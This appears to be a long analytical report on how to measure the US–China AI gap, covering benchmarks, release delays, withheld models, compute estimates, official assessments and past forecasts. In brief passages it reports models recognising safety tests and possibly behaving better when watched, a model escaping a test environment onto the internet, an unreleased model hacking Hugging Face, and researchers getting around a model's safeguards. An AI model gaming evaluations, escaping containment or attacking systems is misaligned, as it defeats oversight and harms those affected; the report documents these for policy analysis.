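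Composite indices are most reliable on the broad order of countries. China is well ahead of third place in four of the five compared here, by 20.5 points in the Chinese innovation index and by about 15 in Stanford's. The exception is the Belfer Center's index, and only if Europe counts as one country. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the compilers share sources such as Epoch AI's list of models and Stanford's AI Index. But China's lead over third place is too large for a modest change in weights to erase.

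Composite indices are poorly suited to measuring the size of the American lead over China. Their scores do not convert into months, and a percentage gap between two scores means little when zero is set by the weakest country in the sample. A government could reasonably use an index to find that its country trails in investment or training, but not to decide how long it has before a rival matches its best model.

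## Judging a rival that keeps secrets

Benchmarks, chip counts and indices depend on what each country publishes or fails to hide, and the two countries hide different things. Leading American developers keep their models' parameters secret and do not release some of their strongest models at all. Chinese developers usually publish the parameters of their leading models but say little about their chips, training data and total costs.

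A published model sets a lower bound on what its developer can do. Kimi K3 proved that Moonshot could build a model that good, but Moonshot may have had a better one it hadn't released. The usual estimate of the gap in months therefore compares two lower bounds. It understates the gap if American developers are further ahead of their public models than Chinese developers are of theirs.

### Finishing a model and releasing it

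Researchers usually date a model by its release, because they rarely know when the developer finished it. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement. If the American developer waits *a* months and the Chinese developer of an equally good model waits *c* months, then

lag between completions = lag between releases + *a* − *c*.

If both developers wait equally long to release a finished model, the lag between releases equals the lag between completions. If the American developer waits three months and the Chinese one waits one month, a six-month lag between releases means an eight-month lag between completions.

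According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview came out. Counting from when OpenAI first had o1, R1 was about 14 months behind, minus however long DeepSeek had R1 before releasing it. The early version of o1 may have been weaker than the one OpenAI released, so the gap was more than four months but probably less than 14.

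Redwood Research, an AI safety group, adds that competition later pushed companies to release models fairly soon after testing them. Chinese delays are harder to establish. scaling01 suspects that American developers test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the real lag.

### The dates of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives unusually exact dates. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that an early version would not damage the company's computer systems, then made that version available to staff on 24 February 2026. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, but gave access only to selected partners. The public got a model of similar ability on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. On Epoch AI's scale, scaling01 puts the two models at 161 and 160.

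Each of these dates gives a different lag. scaling01's trend line has a Chinese model matching Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027:

| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Months until the projected match |
|---|---|---|
| First use inside Anthropic | 24 February | 12.4 |
| Announcement and release to partners | 7 April | 11.0 |
| Public release of Fable 5 | 9 June | 8.9 |

The February date matters most for AI research inside Anthropic, and the June date for ordinary businesses. But the lag between the completion of the two models is probably shorter than 12.4 months. The system card's test results come from the final version, which may not have existed in February, and the Chinese developer will also finish its model some time before releasing it.

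scaling01 used the April date because nobody knows when most other models first became available inside their companies. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* makes clear that Mythos Preview was not a special case: *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that also appear to have been in internal use before release. Redating only one of them would distort the comparison.

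Mythos Preview's date makes little difference to the backward-looking lag. Kimi K3 scored well below Mythos Preview, so the lag depends on when American developers released models about as good as Kimi K3.

### Withheld models and delayed training

The public gap can narrow because the leader stops releasing its best work. Suppose the leader finishes models that score 160 in January, 165 in May and 170 in September, while the follower reaches 160 in July and 165 in November. The follower is always six months behind. But if the leader keeps its last two models secret, the follower appears to catch up in July and take the lead in November.

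OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reported that the model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help. On 26 October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-6.1 Astra might have widened that gap, but it has no public score, so nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

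The US government has also held models back. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reports that it temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards, and that it initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

scaling01 thought in July that such restraint was the most likely reason why Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up, and that nobody would have spoken of catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. When those models came out, the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index did grow, from three points to nine. That supports scaling01's explanation, though Artificial Analysis had also made its tests harder.

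Anthropic's decision in November was different because it delayed a model's training rather than its release. According to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

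If Chinese developers keep their usual pace, the delay shortens Anthropic's lead over them by at least six weeks, about a quarter of a six-month lead. The American lead may shrink by less, because OpenAI and Google don't have to wait.

### Do unreleased models count?

For the economy, the gap between publicly available models is largely the one that matters, because a model has no effect until people can use it. A hospital or a bank gains nothing from a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

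*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies use their best systems internally to speed up their own research, which determines what they can release later and when. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an unreleased Claude model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Unreleased models have also done harm, including a hack of Hugging Face.

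More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. Worried employees may be the most willing to talk to a reporter, but the public mathematical results support the claims about the models' power.

The hidden part of the American lead may grow. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and only 20 percent expected a public release. One predicted that companies would sell smaller models distilled from a secret large one, partly because releasing the large one would let rivals distil it. Chinese developers would then have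 only weaker models to distil, so secrecy could increase their actual lag even as comparisons of public models showed a smaller one.

*Beware delaying public deployment* considers a strategy of keeping a large gap between internal and public models, to give defenders the biggest possible advantage over people who would misuse AI. One reason it gives against delay is that society may cope better with powerful AI if it has had more experience of it.

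Outsiders have few ways to measure how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that it may be especially hard to assess the abilities of the best unreleased models and the damage their theft could cause. Anthropic has started to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with access similar to an employee's, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require them throughout the industry. These evaluators could establish the size of the lead, if the companies let them publish it.

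### Testing weights and estimating compute

Chinese models are easier to examine because anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and give it new tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as high on an index of cyber ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Testers usually err by underestimating what a model can do, for example because they give it poor tools or too little time, which makes China's lag look too long. Leaked test questions make it look too short. Testers also have to wait for a model's weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights on 27 July, as Axios noted, and the first excited comparisons appeared before anyone outside the company could inspect them.

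A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes work by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising such tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so safety results are becoming less reliable. Capability scores would be affected only if models deliberately answered badly, which is not what Neo Research studied.

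The weights also help outsiders to estimate how much computing power a developer used. For a language model, the usual rule is

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

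DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage of training, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or about a sixth of the chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. That rate is believable, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another.

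The reported figures could still be wrong, because the model files show the number of parameters, *N*, but not the number of training tokens, *D*. A developer could report half the tokens and half the chip-hours it used, and the two figures would still be consistent. The rule also leaves out failed runs, small experiments and most of the later training that teaches a model to reason, so it usually underestimates the total compute.

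### Military contracts and job advertisements

Armies rarely let outsiders test their software, but their contracts can reveal some of what they buy. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. They estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included drones and other autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence and software that predicts when equipment will need repair.

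A second CSET study, *Silicon Twist* (2022), looked for chips in Chinese military purchase records. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 individual AI chips it could identify. This is good evidence of dependence on American designs at the time, but Huawei's production has grown so much since then that the finding is little evidence about 2026.

The most important purchases are the most likely to be missing from contract notices, because the military doesn't advertise its most secret ones. Notices can also lead analysts to overestimate capability, since a supplier may call a product "intelligent" when it contains little AI, and a signed contract doesn't prove that the product worked or that soldiers used it. Procurement records are therefore better evidence of what the Chinese military wants than of how its AI compares with the Pentagon's.

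Job advertisements have the same weakness. Those Reuters collected in its investigation of distillation showed that Chinese companies wanted specialists to prepare training material from other models, but didn't show how much those specialists improved any model.

### Buildings, accounts, borders and leaks

The estimate of about 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is based partly on satellite images, which don't show which chips are inside or how many are switched on.

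Corporate filings, such as the accounts that disclosed MiniMax's revenue, provide more precise financial figures. Moonshot has no such public accounts, but Gordon cites a statement from its financial adviser that put its annual recurring revenue above $200 million. Companies generally calculate annual recurring revenue by multiplying a recent month's subscription and similar income by 12, so one good month of about $17 million would be enough to reach $200 million. The typical mistake is to compare this figure with a full year's audited revenue.

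Chinese and Malaysian customs records of the server trade don't match. Such discrepancies can be a sign of smuggling, but customs categories don't specify which chip a server contains.

Leaks can reveal information that no other method can. Unnamed people told the press that DeepSeek's own researchers estimated they were three to six months behind. But those researchers may know only their own company, and readers cannot ask them how they defined the lag.

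Intelligence agencies can combine all of this with intercepted messages and informants. The House committees that blamed distillation for much of China's progress had received classified briefings. Such evidence may be excellent, but outside experts can't correct its mistakes. Agencies may also favour the more alarming interpretation because underestimating a rival seems more dangerous than overestimating it.

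### Who gains from a wrong estimate

Developers have a reason to exaggerate how good their models are. Moonshot said Kimi K3 had "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Gordon, although Kimi K3 won only 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot had chosen. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and a model close to the American frontier would raise the company's value.

Chinese developers have more reason to understate their supply of chips. A company that admitted to using smuggled Nvidia chips would expose its suppliers and invite sanctions, and a good model looks more impressive if its makers had little hardware. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, has said that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". This fits other evidence that Moonshot was short of chips, such as its halt to new subscriptions, but a company with a hidden stock would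 have said the same.

Governments can benefit from overestimates or underestimates of the gap. The gap of about 3 percent that China Daily reported suits a government that wants to impress its citizens and foreign customers. An American official who wants stricter export controls can cite a small gap as proof that they are urgently needed, or a large one as proof that controls work.

Anthropic's position is similar. In May, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. That range suits him, because he needs the American lead to be long enough to allow some slowing down and short enough to justify export controls, but this doesn't make it wrong. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks ten weeks later. Most of those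 benchmarks didn't measure cyber abilities, however, and Kimi K3 did poorly in the British and American cyber tests. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months is also within Amodei's range.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Moonshot's concession that Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models.

### When to hide and when to reveal

Political scientists have studied the same choice in military rivalry. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that revealing a secret capability may deter a rival but also helps it prepare. Revealing the capability is more attractive if the rival would struggle to counter it, and if the state has other ways to achieve the same result if the rival succeeds.

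An attacker has to keep a single software flaw secret, but an AI's ability to find new flaws is much harder to counter. So Anthropic could impress governments and customers by announcing that Mythos Preview had this ability, without giving away the model or the flaws its partners had yet to repair.

China lets companies publish their best models, which American developers can then study and copy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told The Decoder that this surprised him. He guessed that 75 percent of the explanation is strategic blindness, because he thinks the Communist Party sees no existential threat in AI, and that the rest is a shortage of computing power for serving customers. A simpler reason may be that Chinese models trail the frontier, so American developers learn little new from them. If so, Beijing may become more secretive as the gap closes, and outsiders would lose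 their best evidence when they most needed it.

The missile gap is the best-known case of misjudging a secretive rival. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass-producing long-range missiles, and American politicians warned that the United States was falling behind, although it was ahead throughout. In early 1960 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, after studying the first satellite photographs, they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

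Photographs could settle that dispute because launch sites were too big to hide. They can also reveal large data centres, but not an unreleased model, which fits on a rack of disks.

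## Assessments by governments, commissions and think tanks

A net assessment compares two rivals' overall strengths and weaknesses, including how they interact. RAND's *Net Technical Assessment* attributes the method largely to Andrew Marshall, an analyst from RAND who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. Few public reports on AI make such a full comparison, but the method helps explain why official verdicts on the US–China gap differ so much.

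### How net assessment works

*Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* describes net assessment as comparative, diagnostic and forward-looking. Analysts follow a few trends over many years, look for asymmetries (things one side does more easily or cheaply than the other), and ask how each side's choices change the other's. *Surviving and Shaping Long Term Competitions*, a forum essay, notes that Marshall's office preferred simple trends and wargames to very complex models.

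In the classic example, Marshall argued in the 1970s that the United States should keep bombers that could get through Soviet air defences, partly because the Soviet Union would then keep spending heavily to defend its very long borders. That would leave it less money for missiles. An index that gave points for bombers and for air defences would have raised both sides' scores without measuring this diversion of Soviet spending.

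The same reasoning changes what the AI figures mean. Export controls leave Chinese developers short of chips to serve customers, which gives them a reason to publish their models instead. American companies then use those models for free, and American developers lose revenue they would have spent on more chips. Distillation also links the two countries' progress, because it lets Chinese developers advance faster when American developers do.

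Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* comes close to a public net assessment. It compares the countries layer by layer and finds that each depends on the other. If China becomes the world's assembler of robots and self-driving cars, the United States could come to rely on it for them. But China profits from those products only while foreign markets stay open to them.

Walter (2022) recalls in *Assessing “Reflections on Net Assessment” by Andrew W. Marshall* that Marshall wanted the Office of Net Assessment to be "diagnostic but not prescriptive". Most reports on the AI gap recommend policies, so their readers have to consider whether the diagnosis was shaped to fit the recommendations.

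### American verdicts

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. It warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Its vice-chair said the United States lacked the strategy, organisation and resources to win, according to LexLeader's *Who Has AI Advantage in US vs. China?* (2026). The commission wanted Washington to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

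In its latest public threat assessment, published in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges that the United States leads in AI innovation, including chip design. It calls China "the most capable competitor" and expects it to try to take the lead by 2030. It lists talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships as strengths that help China spread AI at scale. The public version contains no estimate of the lag in months, no evidence and no AI policy recommendations, so outsiders can use it for little more than seeing what the agencies chose to emphasise.

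*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a June report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), shows much more of its evidence, including public benchmarks, military purchase records and developers' own documents. It finds that seven Chinese developers trail the leading American ones but already make dangerous models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of complicated software repairs, the best Chinese models solved about 50 percent of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved over 55 percent. In hacking tests, Chinese models could help with single steps of an attack but needed human guidance for complex ones. Remler thought they might overcome this limit during 2026. DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test on which humans averaged 22.6 percent, according to the Chinese translation on Huxiu.

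Huxiu's summary also credits *Red Lines* with the estimate that China is three to 12 months behind, but the report's own executive summary does not estimate the lag. Remler argues against relying on such an estimate because rankings breed "complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows", and would instead ask what Chinese models can already do.

This is sensible for threats to unprepared targets. If a Chinese model can break into a hospital's network, a better American model doesn't by itself make the hospital safer. But the hospital could use the American model to find and fix its security flaws first, in which case the lag matters a great deal. Remler's main recommendation is that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.

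The AI chapter of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission's (USCC) *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, describes a Chinese bid to control the whole chain "from Wafer to Weights". The commission also relies on its own studies. One from August, reported by the Chinese news site 观察者网, argued that American developers had nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting data that cannot be scraped from websites, such as records from factories and robots. Luong's March paper for the commission found that Chinese developers work close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips, and that the whole industry has adopted some of their advances in model design and training.

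According to Radio Free Asia, the commission wants independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models that handle critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data. It would also make companies that export advanced AI chips to China prove that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity, memory or packaging that American buyers need.

Two think tanks focus on open models. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* compares the two governments' AI action plans and finds that both now treat open models as a source of influence. It recommends increasing support for American open models and recalibrating export controls. Williams (2026) of CSIS warned in September, in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground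 to a cheaper, open alternative. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee also want an American alternative, as well as penalties for illicit distillation.

Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) says Chinese models are appealing because they offer "something like 90%" of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. The figure is not based on any scale, so it can only mean that the models are good enough for most purposes.

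### Chinese verdicts

China's government has acknowledged an American lead more openly than its state media suggest. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, but admitted that the country lacked major original results and lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to recognise the gaps and master advanced chips and basic software. In the latest edition of the state-compiled AI innovation index, China still scored 18 points below the United States.

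These admissions also serve to justify spending on self-reliance, but a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would not publish them.

Leaders at Chinese AI companies have been blunter. In early 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), said that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Remler reports that Zhipu said it was pushing every chip to its limit just to run models for customers. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent at most. He explained that serving customers took most of Alibaba's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research on next-generation models.

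DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng later put the lag at six to 18 months. The top of that range is longer than the 12 months in Huxiu's summary of the CNAS report. Tang's statement that the gap may be widening deserves more weight than most. Complaints about chips can help a company win state support, but Zhipu had only recently sold shares in Hong Kong, and the statement was unlikely to help its share price.

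In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including a possible ban on public release (Reuters, cited in The Wire China, 2026). Beijing would have little reason to consider such limits if it thought the models were far behind. This suggests that it thinks more highly of them than Tang's words imply.

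Officials and developers may also want different things from AI. Chan (2026) told the House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use rather than pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds that limits on the industry and Beijing's priorities push developers towards other kinds of progress. But Liang presents DeepSeek as a research laboratory devoted to general intelligence, so the government's goal does not reliably show what every Chinese developer is attempting.

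### Different questions, compatible answers

The British think tank Chatham House argued in August that nobody can yet say whether China or the United States has the better strategy, because they are "running very different races". It made no recommendations, and based its argument on model rankings, downloads and China's diplomacy in the Global South.

| Assessment | Question it asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
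| U.S. Intelligence Community | Who threatens American leadership in AI? | China, largely by spreading AI at scale |
| Remler | What harm can Chinese models already do? | Serious harm, even while they trail |
| USCC | Where do economic ties with China create risks? | In open models, chip exports and data |
| RAND | How do open models bring a country influence? | They are becoming a tool of soft power |
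| Chinese innovation index | Which country is stronger overall? | The United States, by 18 points |
| Tang Jie | Is China catching up? | Perhaps not |
| Chatham House | Which strategy is better? | Too early to judge |

All seven answers could be true. The assessments that discuss chips agree that the United States leads in them, and those that discuss applications or open models consider China strong in them. The American bodies share sources and experts, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. Remler cites the Institute for Progress for the tenfold American advantage in compute and CAISI for other findings. When CNAS launched *Red Lines*, the panel included a fellow of the Institute for Progress and the USCC's director for technology, according to CNAS's *China's AI Capabilities and the Risks to U.S. National Security*.

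The main disagreements are about policy. In an August commentary for CNAS, Remler called for direct action to "degrade China's AI developers". Remler also criticised Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, for saying that people should use excellent open-source models wherever they come from. Huang's view fits Nvidia's interests, because the company sells more chips when more people run such models. Remler's view likewise fits a programme devoted to preserving America's technological edge.

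### CAISI's mandate and its troubles

CAISI can settle some of the factual disputes because its job includes testing Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to research Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how closely they follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. That wording lets officials keep results private. The plan also called on the government to evaluate the models' risks to national security.

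CAISI is in an awkward position because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports to China and promotes American technology abroad. The officials who approve chip exports could be embarrassed if CAISI finds that Chinese models are close behind, and could more easily defend their record if it finds a wide gap.

By June 2026 the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, and CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) criticizes all three for appearing weeks or months after the models' release. This is unfair to the evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which appeared one week after release. The proposed 72-hour limit would also make assessments less thorough. In the quick British and American test of Kimi K3, for example, the overall cyber score depended on a single benchmark.

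On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that CAISI had lost two leaders in four months (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left in April after four days, and Chris Fall left in July after three months. The head of NIST was filling in. Khanna also cited press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda and had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and that the administration had blocked the publication of some assessments.

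The letter is good evidence of turmoil but weaker evidence of who caused it. It relies on news reports and contradicts itself about Fall, who resigned according to one page and was a victim of the White House according to the next. Khanna was the only member of Congress to sign it.

Khanna's letter uses the Kimi K3 test selectively. It quotes the finding that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it" from attempting cyberattacks, and adds that researchers had since seen the model escape from a test environment onto the internet. It also cites experts who think China is only three to six months behind. It leaves out the finding that Kimi K3 was much worse at such attacks than the best American models, which people who urged calm about the model could cite.

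Both sides used real findings, and both can be right because whether a model will help with an attack is separate from how capable it is. A weaker model that complies may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

### Mission and money

A body's mission predicts fairly well what it will study and recommend. Congress created the USCC to report on the security implications of economic relations with China, so the commission is unlikely to conclude that there are none. Global Times' *USCC’s Arrogant Report Lacks Ability to Understand China and the World* (2025) quotes a critic who called the commission's previous report a political document with "pre-set conclusions". The newspaper also has a mission, since it belongs to the Communist Party. The criticism fits the commission's recommendations better than its evidence, since Luong's paper gives Chinese developers plenty of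 credit.

Bodies seen as taking sides can find it harder to gather information. In July 2026 a USCC delegation visited China for the first time in seven years and failed to get many of the meetings it wanted. The analyst Denis Simon, quoted by 观察者网, said that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, and so sees risks and little strategic benefit in letting technology executives speak frankly to its members.

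Funding is a poorer predictor of a report's conclusions. *Red Lines* received funding from Coefficient Giving, a major supporter of AI safety research. Yet Remler accuses members of the AI safety community who favour cooperation with Beijing of wilful ignorance about how the Communist Party uses AI safety. CNAS says it keeps full editorial control, and the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) cites a similar rule for its donors. Such rules protect a report's conclusions, but donors can still choose which questions to fund.

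Companies can influence an assessment more directly when their executives help write it. The 2021 commission included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which stood to gain from a large increase in government spending on AI. The commission's warning about China could still have been correct.

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper that published it, the South China Morning Post, which is another obvious reason for suspicion. But Ryan Fedasiuk, who has no such tie, gave the same estimate that month, though he also told the paper, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

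Translations sometimes add a slant that the original lacks. The Chinese version of *Red Lines* appeared on Huxiu under a headline about American hawks making a rare admission of defeat on two fronts. After the benchmark scores, the translation adds that the gap is gradually narrowing. That remark is not in Remler's sentence, and the original's chart of hacking scores is titled "A Widening Cyber Gap".

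## How past predictions turned out

Official assessments mostly describe the current US–China gap, but people have been predicting its future since at least 2017, and many of the dates they gave have passed.

A prediction is worth scoring only if it names a date and something that others can check. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He didn't say when, or by what measure. The warning looks right if China leads in facial recognition today, but if China doesn't, Zuckerberg can answer that the decline is still to come or that Washington never imposed the restrictions.

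### Early forecasts of a Chinese lead

China's 2017 AI plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2020, Chinese AI was to be "in step with globally advanced levels". By 2025, some of its technologies were to lead the world, and the core AI industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry of over 1 trillion yuan.

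The industrial targets were far too low. The industry minister put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target. But officials decide what belongs in the "core", and the total is a poor measure of the quality of China's models.

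China could hardly miss the technical goal for 2025, because according to the plan it already led the world in speech and image recognition in 2017. The goal for 2020 was harder, and China missed it in language models. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and Jeffrey Ding said in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match it.

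The plan alarmed Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) quotes him as saying "by 2020, they will have caught up" and "by 2025, they will be better than us". He was describing Beijing's timetable, which China missed, since its best model was nearly eight months behind in December 2025. Schmidt himself assumed that the American lead would last another five years and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly", though he set no deadline for this. The first part held up well, since no Chinese company had an equal to ChatGPT when OpenAI released it five years later, in November 2022.

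Schmidt's later warnings were harder to score. *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* (Vanian, 2020) reported that by September 2020 his prediction that China would lead the world depended on what the United States did. In a March 2021 warning, the national commission he chaired moved the possible date to 2031.

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, published *AI Superpowers* in 2018. That year he predicted that China could pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*. In a Council on Foreign Relations lecture, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee argued that Chinese companies had three to four times as many users and that each user left three to four times as much data, so a Chinese company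 would have about ten times as much data as an equivalent American one. He said the extra data would improve the company's AI more than hiring "three brilliant scientists" would.

The two-year forecast can barely be scored because nobody agreed on how to measure business AI, but the argument for it failed. GPT-3 learned mainly from text on the open internet, where Chinese companies had no tenfold advantage. Lee had assumed that no second breakthrough like deep learning was coming, and admitted that this "may very well be wrong". He said that if one came, the United States would probably lead, and that is what happened.

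By July 2019, the conventional wisdom was that China was close to leading the world in AI. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported that Ding thought this was exaggerated, and he turned out to be right over the next few years.

### "Years, not months"

Four years later, Ding and two co-authors made the opposite mistake. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) wrote that China trailed in language models by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them the lag was at least two or three years.

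OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a predicted lag of at least two years implied that no Chinese model would match it before March 2025. On Epoch AI's scale, a Chinese model matched it in May 2024, ten months earlier.

Toner, Xiao and Ding also compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. This part of the essay has proved more accurate, because Chinese developers still rely on American research and, through distillation, on American models. But a cyclist in a slipstream has to stay close, so the comparison fits a lag of months better than one of years.

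### How hard would export controls bite?

In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, well beyond what the American controls were meant to allow. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* found that the process was better than most people in the West realised. The phone also contained Chinese radio chips of a kind that many had thought China couldn't make.

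Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, by contrast overestimated China's prospects for making AI chips. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, published in June 2024, he argued that "7nm is enough" for good AI chips and saw a reasonable chance that China could make them in large numbers within a few years. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, and China was better at both. Two and a half years later, China has plenty of electricity but too few chips, partly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory.

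Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs in artificial general intelligence to the Chinese Communist Party "in the next 12-24 months" (Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024)). Distillation doesn't count as such a leak. The deadline passed in June 2026, but the prediction still can't be scored because a successful theft might never become public.

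The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed much better tests in November 2024. Gwern, in *The State of Chinese AI*, set out an "extreme bear case" in which the controls worked by keeping China's chips scattered in small groups, so that no developer could assemble a cluster for a frontier model. Readers could check it at three dates:

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Did the result that everyone was rushing to imitate come from China? | Largely yes, DeepSeek's R1 |
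| November 2025 | Was the world's best AI data centre in mainland China? | No |
| May 2026 | Were people using a Chinese model for the hardest tasks because it was undeniably better? | No |

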